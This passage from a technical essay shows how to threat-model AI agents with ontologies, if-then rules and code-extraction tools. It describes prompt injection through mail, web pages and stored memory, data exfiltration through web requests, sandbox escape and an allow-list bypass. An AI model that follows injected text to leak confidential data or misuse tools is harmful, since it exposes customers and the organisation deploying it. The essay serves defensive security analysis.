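The web tool is a sink because the URLs it requests can carry data. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that websites commonly log these URLs. The user may not notice the request, which can happen in the background when a page loads an image.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) classifies a company database as confidential but trusted, as the table does. The example assumes that only staff fill in the records. The "trusted" label would be wrong if customers could type into them, for instance in a field for delivery instructions.

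Two of the four tools have more than one role as a source or sink, which is unusual by one published count. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) sorted 12,230 tools from MCP servers into the same three sets. After running the likely candidates, the researchers confirmed that 487 bring in outside text, 406 read private data and 190 send data out. Only 19 belonged to more than one set. Part of the difference is probably due to definitions, since the study gives web fetching as an example of bringing text in and confirmed only six tools that both bring text in and send data out. Mistakes in classifying tools carry through to the results. Most of the false alarms that Wang and colleagues found in a sample of their own warnings came from misjudging what a tool could do.

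### Five rules

In the rules below, *a* and *b* stand for agents, *m* for a memory, *k* for a credential and *p* for a permission. The other letters stand for tools.

If an agent may call a tool that returns untrusted text, the text taints the agent, meaning that whatever the agent does next could be the work of the text's author:

mayCall(a, u) ∧ UntrustedSource(u) ⇒ Tainted(a)

Costa and colleagues make the same assumption in their software for running agents. By default, the software labels a model's reply as untrusted if anything the model read was untrusted, because it can't trace precisely which parts of the input influenced the reply.

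A tainted agent with a state-changing tool risks misusing it:

Tainted(a) ∧ mayCall(a, t) ∧ StateChangingTool(t) ⇒ risksMisuseOf(a, t)

A tainted agent with a confidential source and an outward sink risks disclosing confidential data:

Tainted(a) ∧ mayCall(a, c) ∧ ConfidentialSource(c) ∧ mayCall(a, s) ∧ OutwardSink(s) ⇒ risksDisclosureThrough(a, s)

The disclosure rule formalizes a warning from Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection". In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), he told users never to combine private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. OpenAI uses a similar method for ChatGPT, called source-sink analysis, which it describes in *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026). An attacker needs a source to influence the agent and a sink where that influence becomes dangerous.

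Misuse needs its own rule because the trifecta covers only data theft. Willison acknowledged this limit in *New prompt injection papers* (2025) and welcomed Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) for filling the gap. Under Meta's rule, an unsupervised agent should have at most two of three properties in a session: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change state or communicate externally.

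The misuse rule is stricter because two conditions are enough to trigger it. An agent that reads strangers' messages and books seats triggers the misuse rule, but it passes Meta's test unless the booking system counts as sensitive.

A tainted agent that writes to memory carries the taint into later sessions:

Tainted(a) ∧ writes(a, m) ∧ reads(b, m) ⇒ Tainted(b)

Here *b* can be another agent or a later session of the same one, described in the ABox as a separate individual. Suppose the assistant writes a monthly sales summary using only the query tool and the tool for sending mail. That session calls no untrusted source, so the first rule does not apply. But it rereads the notes, so the memory rule marks it as tainted. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* warns of the same problem in real agents, where an injection that gets into stored memory loads again each time the agent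 starts.

Finally, a credential that permits more than a tool needs gives that tool excess authority:

actsWith(t, k) ∧ permits(k, p) ∧ not needs(t, p) ⇒ hasExcess(t, p)

This is the only rule with a "not", so it has to run as a SPARQL query after the reasoner finishes. It gives false alarms if the list of needs is incomplete.

### The disclosure list

From these facts and rules, the reasoner concludes that the assistant is tainted and that it risks disclosure through the web tool and through sending mail. That makes only two conclusions, because a relation connects two things and *risksDisclosureThrough* connects an agent to a sink. The conclusions don't show where the hostile text came in or which data could leave. A query can recover both:

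SELECT ?u ?c ?s WHERE { :assistant :mayCall ?u, ?c, ?s . ?u a :UntrustedSource . ?c a :ConfidentialSource . ?s a :OutwardSink }

The enumeration returns every way of choosing one tool from each set, and the same tool can fill more than one position. With two tools in each of the three sets, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations.

| Untrusted text enters through | Confidential data comes from | Data leaves through |
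|---|---|---|
| Read mail | Read mail | Fetch web pages |
| Read mail | Read mail | Send mail |
| Read mail | Query records | Fetch web pages |
| Read mail | Query records | Send mail |
| Fetch web pages | Read mail | Fetch web pages |
| Fetch web pages | Read mail | Send mail |
| Fetch web pages | Query records | Fetch web pages |
| Fetch web pages | Query records | Send mail |

One of these combinations, reading mail, then querying records, then sending mail, is also the assistant's normal work. When a customer asks about a delivery, the assistant looks up the order and replies. The rule depends only on which tools the assistant can call, so it cannot distinguish that reply from a leak.

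Costa and colleagues have a policy that allows data out only if every recipient may read it, so a customer could receive details of their own order but not somebody else's address. To apply this policy in advance, the ABox would have to record who may read each piece of data and who will receive each message, but the architect doesn't know the recipients when designing the assistant.

Queries for the other rules give shorter lists.

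| Rule | What the query finds | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Text from mail or the web could lead the assistant to send mail | 2 |
| Disclosure | The eight combinations above | 8 |
| Memory | Text from mail or the web could reach the notes | 2 |
| Excess authority | The tool for reading mail can also send it; the tool for sending mail can also read it; the query tool can read other employees' customer records | 3 |

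That makes 15 findings. The taint rule adds none of its own, since its conclusion only feeds into the others.

### Three changes to the design

Three changes to the ABox affect the disclosure list very differently.

| Design | Untrusted × confidential × outward | Disclosure combinations | Guarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 2 × 2 × 2 | 8 | 0 |
| Without the web tool | 1 × 2 × 1 | 2 | 0 |
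| With approval for sending mail | 2 × 2 × 2 | 8 | 4 |
| With a code-execution tool | 3 × 3 × 3 | 27 | 0 |

Removing the web tool eliminates six of the eight combinations, because the tool is both a source and a sink. In the two that remain, hostile text arrives by email and data leaves by email. The notes could still contain text from web pages the assistant read earlier, so whoever removes the tool should also clear the notes file.

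If outgoing mail requires approval, the architect records the approval step as a separate fact about the call, and the query marks the four combinations that end in sending mail as guarded. All four stay on the reasoner's list, because adding a fact cannot shorten it.

Good evidence supports keeping guarded findings on the list. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97 per cent of its permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so Anthropic also ran a study in which 1,053 paid testers each received one request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6 per cent) refused. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

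The testers were reviewing commands in a test environment, so an employee might take more care over an email to a customer. Anthropic also had a product to promote, an automatic check that blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Such a check would also count as a guard, because it misses some commands. Users rejected 39 per cent of the agent's plans but only 3 per cent of individual requests. This may be because plans need correcting more often, but the company could try showing the employee all the morning's replies together rather than one at a time.

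The four unguarded combinations all end in a web request. An employee who approves every outgoing email could easily believe that nothing leaves without permission. The table of facts could have created the same impression if the architect had classed the web tool only as a source, because the list would then have had four combinations, all guarded.

Adding a tool that runs code, with access to files and the network, has the largest effect. It can download outside text, read private files and send data anywhere, so it joins all three sets. The list grows from 8 to 27 combinations, and in one of them the code tool fills all three positions. *Parasites in the Toolchain* confirmed only two tools that belong to all three sets, one of which executes commands. Requiring approval for outgoing mail would now guard 9 of the 27 combinations, because in the other 18 the data leaves through the web or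 the code tool.

The company can undo most of this while keeping the code tool. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* recommends running code in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the file system and the network. If code in the sandbox can't read private files, take in outside text or send data out, the tool no longer belongs to any of the three sets and the count returns to 8.

The count understates the risk of partial isolation. Cutting off only the network gives 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 combinations, if the files contain no text from outsiders. But Anthropic warns that without file isolation, an agent under an attacker's control could easily escape the sandbox and regain network access.

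Restricting a tool to approved websites may also leave it in the set of sinks. Anthropic's Cowork agent could contact only approved addresses, but these included Anthropic's own service, which accepts file uploads to any customer's account. An outside researcher showed that files could leave through that service. Anthropic now advises treating every function available at an approved address as something the agent can do.

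### From rows to decisions

Fifteen findings are easy to read through, but real programs can have many more. Wang and colleagues' search for routes from prompts to sensitive tools returned 4,357 findings in 238 projects, an average of about 18 per project.

The number also depends on how finely the developer divides the tools. If the developer split the mail-reading tool into two, one for messages and one for attachments, the disclosure list would grow from 8 combinations to 3 × 3 × 2 = 18, even though the assistant could do nothing new.

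A team can avoid this problem by grouping the findings according to the change that would remove them. To find these groups, software can make one change in a copy of the ABox, run the rules again and count the findings that disappear. The team keeps the change that removes the most findings, then repeats the process with the rest. People have to propose the changes, however, because the software has no information about what the assistant is for. For example, removing the tool for reading mail would eliminate nine findings, more than removing any other single tool would, but the assistant could no longer read customers' questions.

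Four changes would leave the assistant able to answer them.

| Decision for the company | Change | Findings removed by this change alone | Findings removed in this order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the assistant need the open web? | Remove the web tool | 8 | 8 |
| What should each credential permit? | Use separate tokens for reading and sending mail, and a database account for each employee | 3 | 3 |
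| Who can receive mail, and what can it contain? | Replace the tool for sending mail with a fixed delivery reply | 4 | 2 |
| Should notes outlast a session? | Delete them when the session ends | 2 | 1 |

The fixed reply is the playbook proposed earlier for delivery questions. It changes state, so the misuse rule still applies. It is no longer an outward sink, because the order details go only to the customer, who is entitled to them.

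The last two columns differ because some findings have more than one remedy. The fixed reply removes four disclosure combinations on its own, but only two if the company has already removed the web tool, because the other two begin with a web page.

The number of disclosure combinations is the product of the sizes of the three sets, so emptying any one set eliminates them all. Meta's advice for a mail agent follows the same logic. The agent could process mail only from trustworthy senders, work without access to any sensitive data, or send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. The office assistant has to read strangers' mail and look up orders, so the company's best choice is to close the sinks. The company can do this by removing the web tool and introducing the fixed reply, but the assistant then can't give any answer that doesn't fit the template.

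Meta would accept human approval as a control on the last property, although it concedes that a user may confirm a warning blindly. It also says the rule does not replace least privilege. Counting findings can understate the value of least privilege. Giving each employee a separate database account removes only one finding and leaves every disclosure combination that involves customer records. But a leak could then expose one employee's customers instead of the whole company's, so the company shouldn't leave this change until last just because it removes few rows.

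If the sales staff need the web, the company can limit the tool instead of removing it. OpenAI lets its agents open an address automatically only if an independent web index, built without access to users' conversations, has already recorded that exact address. An address with a customer's name added would not match. If the company blocked all other addresses, the web tool would no longer be an outward sink and four disclosure combinations would remain. If it instead asked the employee before opening them, as OpenAI sometimes does with its users, the web combinations would stay on the list as guarded. Even with blocking, web pages would remain untrusted, and the agent could leak a little information through its choice of which public page to open. Costa and colleagues accept a similar small leak in their system, where an attacker who sees the order of tool calls may learn something from it.

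Another option is a separate web agent with no access to mail, customer records or the assistant's notes. If the two agents exchange nothing, only the two email combinations remain. If the web agent passes its results to the assistant, the web becomes an untrusted source for the assistant again and the count rises to four.

The four changes in the table remove all but one of the original 15 findings. A stranger's email could still lead the assistant to send a delivery reply. The company can't prevent this without stopping the assistant from answering customers, so it has to decide whether it can tolerate an occasional unwanted reply.

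## What do these models find in real agent code?

One person could describe the office assistant by hand, but real agents have more parts, and their developers keep changing them. In *Automatic Extraction of Security-Rich Dataflow Diagrams for Microservice Applications written in Java*, Schneider and Scandariato (2023) explain that hand-drawn diagrams go out of date because developers find them tedious to draw, struggle to choose the right level of detail, and go on editing the code afterwards. *Checking Security Compliance between Models and Code* (2021) calls the result a disconnect between the design, which contains the security decisions, and the system as built.

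Software can avoid this by producing the diagram from the source code. Schneider and Scandariato wrote a program that does this for Java applications made up of many small services. It searches for keywords that indicate a component or a connection. For example, the line `@FeignClient(name = "account-service")` in the code of a notification service indicates a flow between that service and the account service. On the test applications, 93 per cent of the items it extracted were correct, and it found 85 per cent of those it should have found.

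The program also records which lines of code each item came from. In *How Dataflow Diagrams Impact Software Security Analysis*, Schneider, Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues (2024) asked 24 participants security questions about an application. Correctness was 41 per cent higher when participants had such a diagram, linked to the code, as well as the code itself.

Agents need a different kind of extraction. When a developer writes `Agent(tools=[send_email])`, an ordinary code analyser detects a function call that creates an object. No line of the program calls the mail tool, because the framework calls it later if the model selects it. Wang and colleagues built AgentFlow to recover such hidden connections. AgentFlow and the other graph-based tools below produce typed graphs and search them with queries or if-then rules, and none of them uses an OWL reasoner.

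### From source code to facts

AgentFlow uses a registry of constructs, which are the expressions a framework uses to define an agent's parts or connect them. The registry has 143 constructs from five frameworks, ranging from 15 for CrewAI to 48 for OpenAI's Agents SDK. The earlier program with ResearchAgent and OpsAgent can illustrate the four steps of the extraction.

1. AgentFlow recognises the constructs. The marker `@function_tool` above a function makes it a tool, `HostedMCPTool(...)` defines a tool on an MCP server, and `handoff(...)` permits one agent to pass work to another.
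2. It resolves references. OpsAgent's list of tools contains only the variable name `send_email`. AgentFlow traces that name back to its definition, which includes a setting that requires approval for every message. Without this step, the graph would show the tool but not its guard.
3. It writes out what it has found as facts in a fixed format, which is the same for every framework.
4. It turns the facts into nodes and edges, first within each agent and then between agents.

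| Fact | What AgentFlow adds to the graph |
|---|---|
| BindTool(ResearchAgent, WebSearch) | A component edge between the agent and its tool |
| Call(OpsAgent, SendEmail) | A control edge from the agent to the tool |
| BranchIf(ApprovalPolicy, SendEmail) | A detour that takes the control edge through the approval policy |
| Transfer(ResearchAgent, OpsAgent) | A control edge between the agents |
| InterAgentMsg(ResearchAgent, OpsAgent) | A data edge between the agents |

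AgentFlow's facts have the same form as ABox facts. For instance, *call* means the same as the *may call* relation. A team could therefore load AgentFlow's output into an OWL ontology and run a reasoner on it. AgentFlow also adds a data path between agents that share a memory, even if neither can hand work to the other.

Wang and colleagues compared AgentFlow with two simpler tools, Agent-Wiz and Agentic Radar, on 60 projects of varied sizes.

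| Tool | Projects analysed | Median nodes | Median edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFlow | 59 | 17 | 28 |
| Agent-Wiz | 60 | 4 | 0 |
| Agentic Radar | 31 | 2.5 | 2 |

AgentFlow ran out of time on the remaining project. Agent-Wiz found 282 connections in total, but none in a typical project. Neither of the simpler tools recovered any data flows, so they could not show that text from a web page might end up in an email. The counts measure how much each tool recovered, not how much of it was right. They also depend heavily on the sample. Across Wang and colleagues' full collection of projects, AgentFlow's median graph has 208 nodes and 206 edges, and the paper does not explain why these figures differ from the sample's.

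### The prompt-to-tool query

Once the graph exists, a query can search it for risky patterns. Wang and colleagues' main security query looks for sensitive tools whose inputs a prompt can influence. In slightly simplified notation, it is:

P2T(P) = {(p, a, c) : p ⇝data a, a ⇝ctrl c, (a, c) ∈ E_arg}

Here *p* is a prompt, *a* is an agent and *c* is a tool on a list of sensitive kinds, such as those that send messages or run commands. The arrow ⇝ means "can reach through one or more edges". The query returns every combination of the three that meets all its conditions:

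- **p ⇝data a.** Text from the prompt can reach the agent, either directly or through other agents and shared memory.
- **a ⇝ctrl c.** The program's design lets execution pass from the agent to the tool.
- **(a, c) ∈ E_arg.** The agent itself supplies the tool's arguments, such as the recipient and text of an email.

In the example, ResearchAgent's prompt can influence the message that ResearchAgent hands to OpsAgent. OpsAgent can call SendEmail and fills in the arguments, so the query returns ResearchAgent's prompt, OpsAgent and SendEmail as one finding. ResearchAgent also meets the first two conditions, because execution can pass from it through OpsAgent to SendEmail, but it fails the third because it never fills in an email itself. The third condition therefore helps the developer find the agent that makes the dangerous call.

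The query returns both guarded and unguarded calls because the approval policy does not prevent a match. The disclosure rule did the same for the office assistant.

The choice of sources is a more serious limit. The query starts from prompts, but a hostile web page or email enters an agent as the result of a tool call. The graph already has data edges from tools to agents, so an analyst could add untrusted tool results to the sources to look for indirect prompt injection.

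### What the query found

Wang and colleagues ran the query on 5,399 Python projects from GitHub and found prompt-to-tool risks in 238 of them (4.4 per cent), with 4,357 findings in total. The paper's abstract gives 238 as the number of risks, but the results give it as the number of projects.

| Framework | Projects searched | Projects with findings | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain and LangGraph | 3,823 | 133 | 3.5% |
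| CrewAI | 947 | 10 | 1.1% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | 442 | 63 | 14.3% |
| LlamaIndex | 146 | 27 | 18.5% |
| Semantic Kernel | 41 | 5 | 12.2% |

The last column is not a reliable safety ranking. CrewAI's low share may mean that its projects are safer, or it may mean that AgentFlow misses more in them, because it recognises fewer constructs for CrewAI than for any other framework. The most common danger was a tool that sends data out, found in 129 projects, followed by file access in 74, database queries in 42 and running commands or code in 41. Some projects had more than one kind.

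AgentFlow's query is more selective than Leath and Huang's scanner, which flagged every agent with tools. The query matches only projects that have a sensitive kind of tool, so its results depend heavily on which tools are listed as sensitive.

Two of the paper's authors checked the source code behind 100 of the reports and judged 73 to be real vulnerabilities. Of the 27 false alarms, 25 had a valid path from prompt to tool, so the path was right in 98 of the 100 reports. In those 25, AgentFlow had misclassified the tool. Thirteen of the tools only read local files, seven only read from a database, and five were restricted calculators that AgentFlow had taken for general code execution.

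Some of the tools that caused those false alarms would matter to a different query. A tool that only reads a database cannot do damage alone, but in the office assistant such a tool supplied the confidential data in half of the disclosure combinations. Labelling it "read-only" in the ontology would remove the false alarm while still counting the tool as a source of confidential data.

A further check of 100 agents that had privileged tools but that AgentFlow had not reported found nine missed risks. The causes included tools that the program attaches while it runs and developers' own wrappers around system commands. Nine per cent of these unreported agents had a risk, but calculating the share of all risks that AgentFlow misses would require the total number of unreported agents with privileged tools.

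### Labels that the edges lack

The misclassified tools show that a graph can have all the right connections and still lead to the wrong answer. *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect for a different kind of defect. Its tool, Apsis, looks for mistakes in how developers connected an agent's steps, such as a loop with no exit. One such loop cost $47,000. These mistakes involve no attacker, so the results are not evidence about prompt injection, but the method is similar. Apsis converts programs from six frameworks into one typed graph and applies if-then rules to it.

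Chen and colleagues tested Apsis on 135 faulty workflows from public bug reports, each paired with its corrected version. Rules that used only the structure of the graph found 50 per cent of the bugs. Adding labels that describe how each part behaves raised this to 84 per cent. For example, two steps may run in parallel and write to the same shared variable. One result is lost if the variable keeps only the last value, but not if it merges the values. The graph has the same nodes and edges in both cases, and only a label on the variable distinguishes them.

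Chen and colleagues also compared Apsis's rules with three possible replacements, the language models GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek-V4, on the same workflows. The models detected between 77 and 88 per cent of the faulty versions, about as many as Apsis, but also reported bugs in 49 to 67 per cent of the corrected ones, compared with 8 per cent for Apsis. The test may favour Apsis somewhat, because its rules and the test cases came from the same collection of bug reports. However, Apsis also found 36 previously unknown bugs in other projects, and the maintainers confirmed or fixed all of them.

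### An inventory of the agent's parts

Besides looking for attacks, extraction can be used to compile a software bill of materials, a list of a program's components that lets an organisation tell whether it is affected when one of them turns out to be unsafe. Newer versions also cover AI. According to *AIGen* (Pepe and D'Amici, 2026), the SPDX 3.0 standard has a format for recording models and datasets, but few tools can fill it in automatically.

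AgentFlow produces an inventory by listing everything connected to each agent in the component graph. Wang and colleagues compared the results with those of three existing tools on 100 projects.

| Tool | Components listed | Connections between an agent and its parts |
|---|---|---|
| AgentFlow | 2,295 | Yes, including tools, prompts, models and memory |
| Trusera AI-BOM | 3,615 | None |
| Drako Agent BOM | 971 | None |
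| Cisco AI BOM | 141 | A few, between agents and models |

Trusera's list is the longest, but most of its entries are models and software packages, and none are agents or tools. A list that doesn't record how its entries connect is of little use for threat modelling, because it could show that a company has a mail tool and a web tool but not whether the same agent can call both.

AgentFlow's graph still lacks some things a security review needs, including nodes for credentials. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026) proposes an inventory that includes credentials, approvals and the data an agent can reach. Teams could compare such inventories between versions and attach them to release decisions. If the office assistant's mail tool were given a token with broader permissions, the comparison would show the change even if the agent's code stayed the same.

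*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) would extend the inventory to include the agent's standing instructions, the initial contents of its memory and a fingerprint of each MCP server's software. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if the file does. The survey points out that operators cannot take fingerprints of closed models such as GPT-4 or Claude without access to the weights. If the supplier altered the model but kept its name, the inventory would not show the change.

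### Testing whether a path works

A path in a graph shows that an agent's design permits an attack, but the attack may still fail when the agent runs. *AGENTLENS* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that checks for both. It builds a typed graph of an agent, marks suspected weaknesses and existing guards on it, and finds paths from outside input to critical operations. It then runs the agent to see whether each path leads to a security violation. The paper applies the tool to five widely used open-source coding agents.

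| Agent | Suspected weak points | Paths after filtering | Vulnerabilities confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aider | 60 | 19 | 8 |
| MetaGPT | 83 | 12 | 6 |
| Goose | 303 | 12 | 12 |
| Cline | 58 | 16 | 8 |
| Roo-Code | 31 | 11 | 10 |
| Total | 535 | 70 | 44 |

The 44 vulnerabilities amount to 62.86 per cent of the 70 paths, but this ratio of totals only approximates the share of paths that worked. The number of weak points was a poor predictor of the number of vulnerabilities. Goose had almost ten times as many weak points as Roo-Code but only two more vulnerabilities.

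Twelve of the vulnerabilities have entries in the public CVE register. Aider, for instance, fetched web addresses without checking whether they pointed to an internal network, and MetaGPT could read files outside its own workspace. One of Roo-Code's flaws is an unencrypted connection during an OAuth login. This kind of flaw is older than language-model agents, so a threat model for an agent still needs the rules for ordinary software.

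The number of flaws remaining in the five agents is unknown, so Lv and colleagues estimated what AgentLens misses by testing it on 20 known vulnerabilities in another agent, OpenClaw. It found 15 and raised no false alarms. Claude Opus 4.6, the model AgentLens uses, found at most two on its own.

Lv and colleagues also compared AgentLens with two earlier tools. AgentFuzz, from *Make Agent Defeat Agent* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), tests agents by running them on many variations of a prompt. Agent Audit scans code and configuration files without running anything.

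| Agent tested | AgentLens | AgentFuzz | Agent Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langflow | 11 | 3 | 0 |
| Aider | 8 | 0 | 3 |

Agent Audit's zero on Langflow contrasts sharply with its published results. Zhang, Nian and Zhao (2026) report in *Agent Audit* that the tool found 40 of 42 vulnerabilities, with six false alarms, in a benchmark they built themselves from 22 samples that each illustrate particular flaws. The tool follows data only within a single function, but in a large application data may pass through many functions before it does any harm. Its reports on Langflow included dummy passwords in test files, which look like exposed credentials but don't give access to anything.

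AgentFuzz looks for flaws that a single prompt can trigger, so it misses those that need several steps. AgentLens's lead in the comparison may not come from the graph alone, because AgentLens also uses published reports of similar flaws and a language model that searches the code. But Lv and colleagues found fewer vulnerabilities in Aider when they removed the graph and kept the rest.

### How much is an untested finding worth?

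The share of reported findings that are real differs greatly between published results. One of the lowest figures is for LLMSmith, a tool that reports chains of function calls leading from user input to a dangerous function. Liu and colleagues ran it on the 20 agents they used to evaluate AgentFuzz.

| Tool | Starting point | Confirmed | Method of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMSmith | 342 reported call chains | 10 (3%) | Comparison with known working attacks |
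| AgentFuzz | 828 dangerous function calls | 34 (4%) | Running the agent |
| AgentLens | 70 paths | 44 (63%) | Running the agent |
| AgentFlow | 100 sampled reports | 73 (73%) | Reading the source code |

Much of the difference arises because AgentFuzz's 828 calls include every place where a dangerous function appears, whether or not an attacker can influence it. Liu and colleagues examined 83 calls that AgentFuzz had not reported as vulnerable. In 78, a user's prompt could not control the input. Another four had strict input checks, and one was a vulnerability that AgentFuzz had missed. An accurate data flow graph can rule out most such calls without running any code, so a finding that includes a real path is far more useful than a list of dangerous functions.

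A behaviour in agent code can look dangerous, and even be reproducible, without being a vulnerability. In *Beyond Predefined Sinks*, Cui (2026) searched 67 agent repositories and found 23,866 sensitive operations, with a path from an input to 41 per cent of them. Cui then reproduced 22 sensitive behaviours in controlled tests. One was a confirmed vulnerability and another is awaiting a decision. The other 20 were not vulnerabilities under the conditions tested, because of existing protections or limits on use. Cui did not select the 22 cases at random, so one in 22 is not an estimate for agents in general.

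*Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026) examines automated workflows on the code-hosting site GitHub. Switching off its analysis of guards raised the number of reports from 519 to 881. The office assistant's query marks guarded findings instead of deleting them, so a team can examine the unguarded ones first.

AgentFlow's 73 per cent is higher than AgentLens's 63 per cent only because its findings are easier to confirm. Reading the code can confirm that a prompt can influence a dangerous tool, but not that the model would make the harmful call or that every guard would let it through. AgentLens's ratio also cannot be applied to AgentFlow's 4,357 findings, because AgentLens starts from suspected weaknesses and merges similar paths before testing them, while AgentFlow reports any sensitive tool that a prompt can influence.

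Like AgentFlow's reports, the 15 findings for the office assistant are places to test. But testing can miss vulnerabilities. When Lv and colleagues repeated their tests of Aider five times, they confirmed seven vulnerabilities in some runs and eight in others. The flaw that AgentFuzz missed in its sample needed two interactions, because the agent stored the hostile text during the first and acted on it during the second. A test with only one interaction could miss an attack through the office assistant's notes file in the same way.

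AgentFlow takes a median of 14 seconds per project, and AgentLens averages 40 minutes per agent, so a team could run the structural query after every code change and keep the slower tests for new paths and major releases. Some findings aren't worth testing. If the sales staff don't need the web tool, removing it is quicker than finding out which of its disclosure paths work.

### Agents that extraction cannot reach

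AgentFlow covers Python programs built with one of five frameworks. Wang and colleagues exclude finished agent products, such as Claude Code and OpenClaw, and low-code agents, which people assemble in a visual editor or a form instead of writing a program. Many office workers probably use agents of these two kinds, so the 4.4 per cent figure is weak evidence about the agents they use.

OpenClaw's code is public, but AgentFlow depends on the constructs of known frameworks and works less well when developers have invented their own structure. AgentLens can analyse such programs because it uses the code's classes, functions and configuration. Customers of a closed product lack the source code and a complete list of guards, so neither method can produce a full graph for it.

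Low-code visual editors such as Flowise and Langflow can export an agent as a structured file that lists its components and connections. Apsis reads these files and found 83 per cent of the bugs in the Flowise examples and 92 per cent in the Langflow examples. A similar program could extract facts for a threat-modelling ontology if the platform lets users export their agents.

An agent's code may not show which tools the agent can use on remote servers. It may contain only a server's address, while the server supplies the list of tools and can change it later. Agent Audit has a command that connects to a running MCP server and reads the descriptions of its tools without calling them. This provides the missing names, but the descriptions don't show what a tool's code does or which credentials it uses.

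If the sales company had bought its office assistant as a closed product, the company would have to write the ABox from the supplier's documentation and the permissions visible in its own mail and database systems. The company could see, for example, that the assistant's token allows sending mail, but might not learn that the assistant keeps notes between sessions. It could ask the supplier for an inventory that includes memory, tools and guards, and treat anything left out as unknown.

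## Where do the rules fail when the agent's behaviour is not fixed?

A data flow diagram depends on whoever draws it knowing the flows. Engineers seldom have to state this assumption, which is reasonable for ordinary software. If a shop's payment service writes to a database, a developer programmed it to, and it will make the same connection tomorrow. Li and colleagues point out that conventional security auditing relies on this stability, because an auditor can trace a suspicious action back to its cause through fixed control flow and data flow.

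The office assistant has no equivalent line of code. Whether it queries the customer records after reading an email depends on how a language model responds to that email, and two runs on the same email may differ. Although the method is built on known flows, it handles these unpredictable choices fairly well. Its more serious failures come from incomplete descriptions and from questions that a list of paths cannot answer.

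### Why unpredictable choices need not matter

To list threats, a team needs to know which flows could happen, not which ones will. The best defence of the method is an argument with three premises:

- **Coverage.** Everything the agent takes in or does passes through a tool that the description includes.
- **Typing.** Each tool's labels include everything the tool can return, send out or change.
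- **Mixing.** The description links every tool's output to every tool's input.

If all three are true, every path that data really takes through the agent is in the threat model. (The user's requests and the notes file need the same treatment as tools, but the argument is shorter without them.)

To see why, take any piece of data that passes through the agent. By coverage, it came in as the output of some tool in the description and went out as the input of another. By mixing, the description already contains that pair. The same is true of every piece of data in every possible run, so

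R ⊆ O × I

where R is the set of flows that can really occur, O is the set of tool outputs, I is the set of tool inputs, and O × I contains every way of pairing one with the other. A longer path, such as one from a web page to another agent to an email, is a series of such steps. By typing, the tools at the two ends of the path carry the labels that the threat rules look for, so the reasoner lists the threat.

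This argument doesn't depend on the language model's choices. A different reply uses different pairs from O × I, but no reply can add a pair to the set. The analysis is therefore sound, meaning that it lists every flow that happens, though it may also list some that never do. Wang and colleagues follow the same reasoning when they over-approximate a program's behaviour. Costa and colleagues describe their labelling of an agent's data as sound but possibly too conservative. They model the language model as a function that takes the conversation and the tool descriptions and returns either an answer or a tool call. Their proof assumes that the same input always produces the same reply, but it holds whatever that reply is.

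Data can leave through one tool and come back through another, as when an agent updates a customer record and a later query returns it. The description therefore has to show that both tools use the same database, or the path will appear to end at the update.

Some leaks also involve no tool input. Costa and colleagues exclude timing and the length of network packets from their guarantee. Someone watching the company's encrypted traffic might infer from a message's size that the assistant attached a long document, and a list of tools would not reveal this leak.

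They also accept the small leak through the order of tool calls, because preventing it would mean banning almost every publicly visible call once the agent has read something confidential. A threat model can be stricter, because it only produces warnings. The pair that links the customer records to the web tool covers both a request that contains a customer's name and a request that the assistant made because of what it read in a record.

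### Tools that nobody described

Coverage is the easiest premise to break. Wang and colleagues note that agents can find, install and configure new tools while they run, including MCP servers and *skills*, which are packages of reusable functions.

Suppose a salesperson asks the office assistant to arrange some meetings, and the assistant installs a calendar tool. Strangers can send invitations to the calendar, the calendar contains private appointments, and the assistant can use invitations to send text to outside guests. The tool therefore belongs to all three sets in the disclosure rule, and the number of combinations rises from 8 to 27, as it did with the code-execution tool. A threat model written before the installation would still list the original eight, which would all be correct, and nothing in the list would show that it was out of date.

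The remedy is to rebuild the threat model whenever the tools change. Wang and colleagues report that AgentFlow finishes 95 per cent of projects in under three minutes, so speed is not an obstacle. It is harder to ensure that the analysis finishes before the agent first calls the new tool. The surrounding software must block the new tool until then.

A team without such a mechanism can describe the installer as a tool that belongs to every set, because a tool it installs could belong to any of them. The list of threats will be long from the start, but it will already include those the calendar could introduce.

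Rebuilding also depends on the software recognising the new tool. Agent frameworks change quickly, and Wang and colleagues say that AgentFlow's registry of constructs must be updated as they change. If a framework adds a new way to attach tools and the registry lacks it, the graph may omit the nodes for tools attached that way.

#### Effects behind a tool

Even when the list of tools is complete, a tool call can have effects beyond the tool itself. Software that intercepts tool calls can inspect a proposed call, but Zhang and colleagues point out that the processes the call starts, or the remote services it contacts, may do things the software can't observe.

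Suppose an agent saves a report to a folder that another program synchronises with a partner company. The agent has only written a file, but the report leaves the organisation. An architect who knows about the synchronisation can label the file-saving tool as an outward sink. For effects that nobody knows about, it is more reliable to isolate the agent, for example by having it write to a folder that no other program reads.

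#### Credentials that nobody assigned

An *acts with* fact covers only a credential that somebody gave to a tool. An agent with broad access to its own machine may find other credentials.

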